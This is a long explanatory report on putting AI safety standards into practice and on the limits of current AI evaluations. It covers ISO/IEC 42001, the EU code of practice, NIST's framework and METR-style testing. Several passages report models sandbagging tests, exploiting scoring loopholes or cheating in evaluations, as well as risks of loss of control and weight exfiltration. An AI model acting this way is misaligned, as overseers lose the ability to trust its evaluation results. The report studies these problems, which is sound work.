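# Implementing AI safety standards when evaluation tools are immature and legal enforcement is absent

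## What is an AI safety standard, and who makes firms follow it?

An AI safety standard is a written, agreed set of requirements or practices against which someone can judge an AI system, the process that produced it or the organisation behind it. Some standards cover a narrow technical matter, such as how to measure bias in a model's answers, and others cover how a whole company handles risk. The standards with the most at stake concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and deal with dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a system escaping human control.

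Many AI safety requirements depend on tests that do not yet give reliable results, and often no authority can punish a firm that does not meet the requirements.

### Standards, laws and promises

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), a study based on interviews with 50 specialists in AI standards, adopts this definition. It sets aside a broader one from the political scientists Büthe and Mattli, which also includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities, because it covers too many kinds of document for the study's purpose. The broader definition is hard to do without in AI safety, because companies,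 their consortia and government institutes write a good deal of the detailed guidance on frontier models, and firms use it much as they would use a formal standard.

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory. *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022), a trade handbook from the Standards Alliance, gives both definitions and adds that compliance with a standard becomes mandatory when lawmakers refer to it in a regulation.

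Whether a firm has to follow a rule depends on the kind of document that contains it. Suppose the rule is that a developer must test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. If a legislature enacts it, a firm that skips the test breaks the law. If an agency issues it under powers the legislature has granted, it is a regulation and binds in the same way. If ISO publishes it, firms can choose whether to adopt it. A code of practice usually falls somewhere in between. Signing the European Union's code for general-purpose AI is optional, for example, but the code gives firms a way to meet their legal duties. A firm can also write the rule into its own policy, which its managers can later rewrite. If the firm announces the rule publicly or signs up to it at a summit, it has made a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that carries no legal penalty if the firm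 breaks it.

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, legislators state the results that firms must achieve, and technical experts write "harmonised standards" that set out the method (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023). Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities and courts presume it has met the legal duties the standard covers. A firm may work from the text of the law instead, but then it gets no such presumption. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, applies this to general-purpose models as well as to "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses that call for stricter rules.

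### Cleaning logs and bacteria counts

A health inspector can check that a restaurant's staff have signed the cleaning log every night. Signing the log is a process requirement, which concerns what the organisation does. The inspector can also swab a chopping board, have a laboratory count the bacteria and compare the count with a limit. That limit is an outcome requirement because it applies to the result, whatever process the kitchen followed. The log is easy to check but also easy to fake, and even an honest log doesn't guarantee a clean board. The bacteria count is much closer to what diners care about, but it is useful only if the laboratory can count bacteria reliably and somebody has decided how many are too many.

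Experts on product standards generally prefer the second kind. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that a standard describe how a product should perform and leave the design to the manufacturer. Its example is a water pipe. A standard might set the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and let the maker choose the material. A standard that instead required copper of a given thickness and diameter would rule out stainless steel, however well it performed.

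The advice assumes that a test exists. In food safety, experts can decide that a food is acceptable if a representative sample contains less than a certain number of parts per million of lead, and non-experts can then apply the limit. Pouget and colleagues contrast this with Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable". A standard could say to whom the risk must be acceptable, who should judge it and which hazards they should consider. Pouget and colleagues doubt that it could set a numerical limit, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience with stable products. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that frontier developers' safety policies also typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power.

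### Who writes them

ISO and IEC are the main international bodies writing AI standards, which they do through a joint committee. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, and the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes the resulting documents as voluntary and based on consensus. The best known for AI is probably ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and it is drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act. In the United States, NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

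Governments have also brought firms together to agree on codes and pledges, including the EU's code of practice and the commitments that 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the Seoul commitments, the developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks.

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which capabilities it tests for in its most dangerous models and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security and monitor use more closely. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They call the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in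 use, and report wide variation in scope, thresholds and enforceability.

Formal bodies have left much of the standard-setting to companies, partly because they work slowly. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) notes that AI has no agreed definition and that the technology changes quickly and differs between applications, so a standard tied to one design may soon be useless. The same workshop report says a new workplace safety standard from the US regulator can take 10 to 12 years. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few firms adopt the formal international AI standards that do exist, partly because these overlap with documents from consortia and government institutes.

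### From requirement to consequence

A standard has little effect until somebody checks whether a firm meets it. This checking is generally called conformity assessment, which ISO and IEC define as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The whole process can be viewed as a chain with four links: a requirement, evidence about whether the firm meets it, a judgement on that evidence, and a consequence.

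Children's products in the United States show how a safety standard can be set, tested and enforced. The Consumer Product Safety Commission sets requirements. Independent laboratories test the products, and their reports provide the evidence for judging whether a product complies. Civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system back up this process.

Writing about AI often blurs together several terms for different steps in checking whether a firm meets a standard. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or can be made to do. It supplies only evidence; Carnahan and Phelps say explicitly that testing does not include a statement that the product complies. In an audit, an independent outside party with access to non-public information examines a firm's claims, systems and practices, both gathering evidence and weighing it. Certification is a formal statement,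 from a body independent of both maker and user, that the requirements are met. When the maker issues that statement itself, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Surveillance repeats the checks after the first approval, and accreditation tests the competence of those who do the checking.

Carnahan and Phelps say a maker's own word that its product complies is usually good enough if the risk from a non-compliant product is low, suitable penalties exist, or bad products can be taken off the market. Frontier AI fits these conditions badly because the potential harms are severe and penalties are often missing. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) once they are published. Yet the public mostly has to rely on the developer's word. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised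 external audits of whether developers keep to their frameworks. The guidance on how to build such checks is also unfinished. ISO/IEC 42007, on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI, was still a draft in the autumn of 2026, and the OIML's *International Standards on AI* lists 3 November as the closing date for comments.

### Where the chain breaks

The first difficulty is judging from test evidence whether a model meets a requirement. Suppose a developer's policy rules out releasing a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, and in testing the model gives poor answers. The model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have held back, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model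 will behave in real use. They add that when a team hunting for flaws finds none, this does not show that the risk is low. An evaluator may therefore have to report that the evidence cannot settle whether the model meets the requirement. Several developers faced roughly this situation in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards.

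The second break occurs when a firm is judged to have fallen short of a standard and nothing happens. Some standards need no outside enforcement. A railway company that lays track to the wrong gauge finds that its trains cannot run on the neighbouring line. Roberts and Ziosi argue that, for this reason, firms need little encouragement to adopt standards that make products work together. Safety standards are different because much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people, so firms typically need pressure from regulators, customers or concern for their reputation. In some industries, a dominant buyer applies that pressure by demanding certificates from its suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to work less well for AI, where the same model serves customers in many sectors and no single group of buyers has as much power.

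Enforcement can be missing to different degrees, and the purely voluntary promise is at one extreme. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the pledges that leading AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards. It notes that such measures carry no penalties and often no means of monitoring. A company can decline to sign, or it can sign and then do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody outside can verify.

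A law whose duties do not yet apply is stronger than this. The AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Firms have reason to prepare because they know the rules are coming, but they may wait if they suspect another postponement.

In the remaining case, a law is in force but the authority behind it cannot check what firms report. This is a risk with transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which sets requirements for frontier developers on safety frameworks and incident reporting. An authority can easily notice that a report is missing, but it will have more trouble discovering that one is misleading, because developers hold most of the relevant information, including the problems that arose in training and the results of internal tests.

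Immature evaluation tools and the absence of legal enforcement make each other worse. If no test can reveal a breach, courts have no proof of it, customers have no reason to go elsewhere and journalists have nothing to report. A heavier fine would not change that. Wang and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem when they scored companies on public documents alone. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing, or that it had acted but published no proof. A company may also have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its promise to protect them.

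A firm that faces no penalty for ignoring a standard also has less reason to pay for better tests or to let outsiders run them, especially when the tests are most likely to reveal problems with its own product. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

The argument is weaker for process requirements. Even if nobody can prove that a model is unsafe, a court can establish that a firm published no safety framework or failed to run a required test. Lawmakers who doubt the tests therefore have a reason to require documents and procedures. SB 53 consists largely of such requirements.

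## What does a firm have to do to meet a standard?

To meet a standard, a firm has to show that it satisfies each requirement with evidence a sceptical outsider could inspect, such as a record, a test result or a signed decision. Some requirements take only a few weeks of careful paperwork, but a firm can fully meet others and still not know whether its system is safe.

### A documented risk assessment

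ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). An organisation must establish who is responsible for its AI work, consider the risks and respond to failures, but the standard doesn't limit how often an AI system may go wrong.

One of the standard's main requirements is an AI risk assessment. The firm first writes criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then lists what could go wrong, works out the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria. For risks that need treatment, it chooses safeguards, compares them with a reference list in the standard's annex, and justifies any listed ones it leaves out. Managers have to approve whatever risk remains. The firm repeats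 the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and it keeps a record of the results.

The evidence is usually a risk register, which can be a spreadsheet with one row per risk, along with dated minutes and approvals. Often the only tool used to produce the register is a scoring scale, such as one to five for likelihood and one to five for severity, which a group of employees applies in a meeting. They could complete a first version of the register without running the AI system.

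An auditor with access to the files can check nearly all of this, including whether the team reassessed the risks after the last big change. Customers mostly see only the certificate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it had obtained one for four of its AI services, and a follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. A customer can reasonably conclude that AWS manages those four services in an orderly way, but the certificate is no evidence about its other AI products. Nor does it give AWS the AI Act's presumption of conformity. European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, for that purpose.

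### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the third, which is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chapter's chairs say they drafted it assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

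The chapter's ten commitments cover the whole life of a model. A company that signs commits to writing a safety framework and reassessing it at least once a year. For each model, it must identify the systemic risks, including four that the chapter names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It analyses these risks, partly by testing the model, and adds safeguards where needed. It secures the model's weights and sends the EU's AI Office a "Model Report", normally by the day of release. It also assigns responsibility for risk internally, keeps records and reports serious incidents, within two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that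 may influence what other countries expect of frontier developers.

The hardest of these duties is probably deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the company has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. For biological weapons, a company might put a model in the lowest tier if it tells a novice no more than a search engine would, in the next if it helps with some difficult steps, and in the highest if it can guide a novice through the whole process. The company explains why the risk is acceptable at a given tier and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities the tests missed, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. If the risk is acceptable, the company may release the model. Otherwise it has to hold the model back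 or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. A company may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", a grid of probability against impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. In effect, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, although it has to justify that decision to the AI Office.

In the Model Report, the company has to justify the decision in detail, name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The tests include question sets, simulated attacks and "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Testers have to work at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as criminals trying to misuse the model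 would. For most risks, the code treats 20 business days as an appropriate time for testing. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a template for the framework behind decisions like this one, with sections on accepting risk and on when the company expects to reach higher tiers.

More outsiders can check this decision than can check an ISO risk register. The AI Office receives the Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires, and the public gets at most a summary. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already accepted as safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the latter case, the company must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty.

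These readers can all check whether the company followed the steps and whether its argument is coherent, but they have no agreed limit to compare its conclusion with. The code also repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which ties the requirement to what the field can currently do. If the best available test for mass manipulation, for example, is poor, a company that runs it carefully has arguably met the testing requirement, though the safety margin should then be wider.

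### Keeping the weights from a named attacker

Signatories must also protect their models against theft. They first write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include non-state outside groups and the company's own insiders. A company is exempt if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable model, since a thief would then gain little.

Much of the rest is a list of specific measures. The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and encrypts stored copies with at least 256-bit security. It limits who and what can access the weights and reviews those permissions at least every six months. It runs background checks on staff who might get access, and it puts the model in a closed environment so that the model can't copy out its own weights. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves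 the same purpose, but it has to explain the change in its Model Report.

The company's evidence would include the device register, access logs, encryption settings and reports from red teams, which are people the company asks to try to break in. An outsider with access can confirm that the encryption is on, but it is harder to establish whether the defences as a whole would stop the named attacker. If a red team reaches the weights, the company has missed its goal, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the company has met it, because a foreign intelligence service might spend years on the same target, bribe an employee or use a software flaw that nobody else knows about.

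Even so, this requirement is easier to assess than the previous one, because people broadly agree on what counts as theft and security engineers can learn from a long record of past break-ins. The bigger limit is that few people outside the company and the AI Office are likely to see detailed results of security reviews. The code calls for independent reviews mainly where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and the details would be useful to thieves.

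### Why "measure" is the hardest function

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and training, and applies to the other three. "Map" means setting out what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could harm and how much risk the firm will tolerate. "Measure" means testing and monitoring the system. "Manage" means acting on the results, which may include deciding not to release the system. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 in December, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in the title.

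People who know the business can do most of the governing and mapping through discussion, but measuring requires tests that work. NIST has published a comparison of its framework with ISO/IEC 42001 that lists 22 items under the measure function. One requires a firm to demonstrate that its system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely. Another requires the firm to evaluate whether its testing methods are effective.

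NIST's AI Risk Management Framework asks firms to document any risks that they "will not – or cannot" measure, and to consider ways of tracking risks for which no metric exists yet. This documentation at least shows readers where the gaps are. But in the next function, "manage", someone has to decide whether to release the system with those risks still unmeasured.

### What a certificate leaves open

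Suppose a firm's risk register lists the danger that its AI agent will reveal one customer's details to another, and the team has rated the likelihood as "low". An auditor finds that the entry exists, that the team reviewed it in March and that a manager approved it. That is enough for the firm to keep its certificate, even though nobody has established that the likelihood is low.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to design its risk assessment so that repeated rounds can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A strict auditor could challenge the firm to show that its results are valid. But the firm chooses what to measure and how, and the standard's main clauses prescribe no particular test of an AI system that the auditor could insist on. Consistency is easier to check because two teams can score the same risks separately and compare their answers, although they may agree and both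 be wrong.

Supporters of process standards can answer that a good process lets a firm measure and correct its systems later. A firm that has kept its old model versions, conversation logs and incident records can go back to them when a better test appears, instead of starting again. When a firm fails to meet a requirement, ISO/IEC 42001 also obliges it to look for the cause, find out whether similar problems exist elsewhere and review whether the fix worked. The EU code goes further and can oblige a company to update its Model Report when testing methods advance significantly.

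How well this answer works depends on the harm. A customer-service agent's mistakes are mostly small, frequent and reversible, so a firm that logs them and fixes the causes will probably make its product safer. But a firm can't recall model weights once they have been stolen or published. And if a model helps someone carry out a biological attack, even a firm with a good incident process will find the cause only after people have been harmed.

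### A worked example

A hypothetical company with 200 employees sells a customer-service agent that runs on a model rented from a frontier developer. The agent answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. These tasks are not among the high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which include sorting job applications and credit scoring, so the company would probably avoid the Act's strictest duties for permitted systems. But a large client wants to know how the agent measures up against ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, so the company picks eight requirements and fills in a table.

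| Requirement | Where it comes from | What the company can produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a list of AI systems | NIST, Govern 1.6 | An inventory with a named owner for each system | Can show now |
| Assess risks and repeat after major changes | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8.2 | A dated risk register | Can show now |
| Get management approval for remaining risks | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.3 | Signed minutes | Can show now |
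| Investigate and correct failures to meet requirements | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2 | A log of problems, causes and fixes | Can show now |
| Control products from suppliers | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8.1 | A contract and the model developer's published documents | Can show in part |
| Show performance in conditions close to real use | NIST, Measure 2.3 | Graded answers to past customer questions | Can show in part |
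| Evaluate security and resilience | NIST, Measure 2.7 | Results of attempts to trick the agent into leaking data or paying false refunds | Can show in part |
| Demonstrate that the agent is safe and its remaining risk tolerable | NIST, Measure 2.6 | Test results for a few known failures | No accepted test |

The supplier row is only partly complete because the company can't examine the rented model and relies on what the developer discloses, and developers have been disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. It also compared seven popular models and found that only one developer had published results on more than two of a set of common safety and responsibility benchmarks, although developers do run private tests.

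To test performance, the company can replay a thousand old conversations and have its staff grade the answers. Published scores are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on the test and its conditions. Stanford HAI reports that the 15 best performers stated falsehoods between 1.8% and 5.4% of the time when summarising news articles, while the rates for 26 models on a test of factual knowledge ran from 22% to 94%. The two tests cover different models and aren't directly comparable, but a buyer would get a very different idea of the problem depending on which one they saw. On one security benchmark, several frontier models earned good safety ratings in normal use, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

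The last row is difficult even though the company can measure parts of it. Suppose the company decides to tolerate a leak of customer data in at most 1 of every 10,000 conversations. If it runs 30,000 test conversations and sees no leak, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below that limit. (At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no leak would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%.) This calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble a random sample of real ones, but someone who wants to steal data doesn't behave like a random customer and will keep trying until something works. The company would also have to repeat the test for every other kind of harm, and again whenever the developer updates the model. Nobody has settled which harms to include or what rate is tolerable for each.

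The company could still seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification with the last row unfilled, since that row comes from NIST's framework. Certification may well satisfy the client, but it would mainly show that the company is well organised, not that the agent is safe.

### Adoption and cost

In a 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 36% of organisations said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 33% said the same of NIST's framework. More named the EU's data protection law (60%) and the AI Act (43%). The survey left out China, and a firm could have reported an influence just because a manager had read the standard.

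Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, is harder to count. It is not among the 16 standards listed in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of certificates worldwide. The survey gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, and almost 1.5 million for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 was about a year old by the end of 2024, so a small number of certificates would not be surprising.

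Spending figures cover responsible AI in general, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal advice, rather than the cost of meeting any one standard. About 80% of organisations with revenue under $1 billion told Stanford HAI and McKinsey that they expected to spend less than $5 million, and half of those expected to spend less than $1 million. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more.

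Bigger companies spend more, but the work can take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If the 200-person company has revenue of $30 million and spends $500,000 on this work, it spends 1.7% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $30 billion that spends $50 million uses less than 0.2%. In the same survey, more organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle (59%) than limited resources or budgets (48%) or technical limitations (38%).

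A small company can probably afford the requirements in the top half of the table. It needs somebody to maintain the records, an internal auditor who doesn't audit their own work and, if clients insist, an outside certifier. It probably can't pay for the testing the EU code expects of frontier developers, which requires specialists in each type of risk, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and independent evaluators. The code makes concessions to smaller signatories, such as letting them write a less detailed Model Report and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. But few companies of that size train frontier models, so the concessions probably matter to very few.

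Frontier developers can afford the specialists and the computing power. Time may be scarcer for them, because 20 business days is long enough for a competitor to release first. They also cannot buy an accepted test of whether a model is safe. The small company has the same problem, since it builds on a frontier developer's model and is even less likely to devise such a test itself.

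## How far can the available tests be trusted?

Today's tests are fairly good at showing that an AI model can do something, but much worse at showing that it can't, or that it will behave well once millions of people use it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites two reasons for this gap from the *International AI Safety Report*: some models get inflated scores, and test settings can differ greatly from the real world. Bengio and colleagues also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the tests.

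Weak tests contribute to what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave the public exposed to harm. A firm deciding whether to release a new model has much the same problem.

### What a time horizon measures

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what its makers say it measures. A French exam has high construct validity if the pupils with high marks can read and speak French. AI tests often use a set of questions or tasks as a stand-in for something vaguer, such as "reasoning" or "autonomy".

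The best-known attempt to give AI scores a practical meaning is probably the "time horizon" published by METR, the evaluation organisation. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly software tasks. For each AI agent, it then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The agent's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. It may finish them in minutes, but it fails too often to be relied on for tasks of that length.

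METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These numbers rest on the assumption that the time a person needs for a task is a good measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it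 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. One extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but one extra point on an AI score is not always the same gain in ability. If a safety framework called for stronger safeguards each time a model's horizon doubled, some doublings would represent much bigger jumps in ability than others.

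The human times are uncertain too. Few people attempt the longest tasks, and for some tasks nobody succeeds, so METR has to estimate the time another way. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable a given model is. This limits their use in frontier safety frameworks, which set thresholds at particular levels of capability.

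### Right once or right every time

A model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time, because it normally picks its words partly at random. It can also solve a problem but fail the same problem when the names are changed. Most published scores don't show this inconsistency, because they are averages based on one attempt at each question.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote the questions in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. They kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved the original without tools, and they removed 115 more families for ambiguous wording, wrong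 reference answers or similar faults. That left 544 questions in 136 families. They put each question to 18 models six times.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

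Small error rates compound quickly when a model has to answer the same question correctly 16 times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 percentage points behind on a single try, at 91.2%, but it got all 16 right only 63.0% of the time.

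Rewording a question matters as much as repeating it. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four reworded questions, in most cases (61% to 85%, depending on the model) it failed on only one of them and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A model's refusal of a dangerous request is therefore only limited evidence of how it will respond to the same request in other words.

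The exam results also cast doubt on people's intuitions about which tasks are worth testing. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Testers therefore can't safely assume, as they could with a person, that a model that passes a hard exam can also do simple tasks like counting objects.

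The researchers deliberately chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't predict how these models do in everyday use. They also have no comparable figure for people. People answered each original question once and were right 91% of the time, so nobody knows how often a person would get 16 out of 16. The score also mixes ability with willingness to answer, because refusals count as failures. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 percentage points.

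The score a standard should use depends on the harm. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 69% of the time on a single try, at least once in four tries 84% of the time, and on all four tries 53% of the time. Someone who wants help with a weapon can keep asking until the model gives a good answer, so a test for dangerous abilities should count the best of several tries. An agent that pays refunds for a company needs to be right every time, so a test of its reliability should count only success on every try.

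### A failed test and a missing ability

Test results set a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves a problem without cheating has the ability to solve it, but one that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, other tools or more computing time. The gap between this bound and the model's actual ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's best performance.

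A single setting can greatly change a model's test score. Many models can "think", or write out intermediate steps, before they answer, and users can choose how much. With almost no thinking, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55% of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on a single try. At high effort it answered 84%. A tester who had tried only the lower setting would have underestimated what the model can do. Criminals might also make a model more capable by giving it better tools or training it further on specialist material.

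More effort doesn't always help. Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at low and very high effort. For Gemini 4 Carbon, extra thinking greatly improved consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions but raised it by only 3 percentage points on vision questions. A tester who gets no improvement from one kind of extra effort can't tell whether the model has reached its limit or whether another kind would have helped.

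A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. METR considered this possibility when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and concluded that this was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and METR says the answers increased its confidence. An evaluator without access to the reasoning and the answers would have had the same scores but less reason to believe them. METR expects that extending the approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

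Scores can also be too high. The same review caught many cases of GPT-5 cheating. A model that finds a loophole in the scoring gets credit for a task it hasn't done, and a model that saw the questions in training may have memorised the answers. Kelly and colleagues guard against memorisation by publishing only 112 of their 544 questions. Testers should therefore check how a model got its answers before claiming that it has an ability.

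### Tests that wear out

A test is most informative when models pass some of it and fail the rest. Once the best models pass nearly all of it, their scores no longer show which is better or where the limits of their abilities lie. This is a serious problem for safety because developers have often argued that a model is safe because it fails certain tasks. They can't make this argument for a new model that passes those tasks. The model may still be harmless, but its developer needs harder tests to show it.

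METR has had to keep adding tasks for this reason. In early 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards, the new set was also becoming too easy. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, it contained 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and in February Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, though only four reliably.

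*Humanity's First Exam* may not stay useful for long either. Its makers picked questions that models available in the spring and early summer of 2026 got wrong, but by publication in November the best model already scored 92.4% on the strictest measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% on the same measure between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

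Much of the work that matters for AI safety, such as choosing a research direction, is also hard to test because it has no answer key, whereas software either passes its checks or fails them. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs, none of which they considered useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

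Those ratings take time and depend on the opinions of a few experts, who may disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. As models master the tasks that computers can mark, evaluators will have to rely more and more on expert judgement.

### From the test to the job

Tests favour work with clear instructions and checkable answers, and so does AI training. A developer can have a model attempt a million programming problems, check the answers automatically and reinforce whatever worked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

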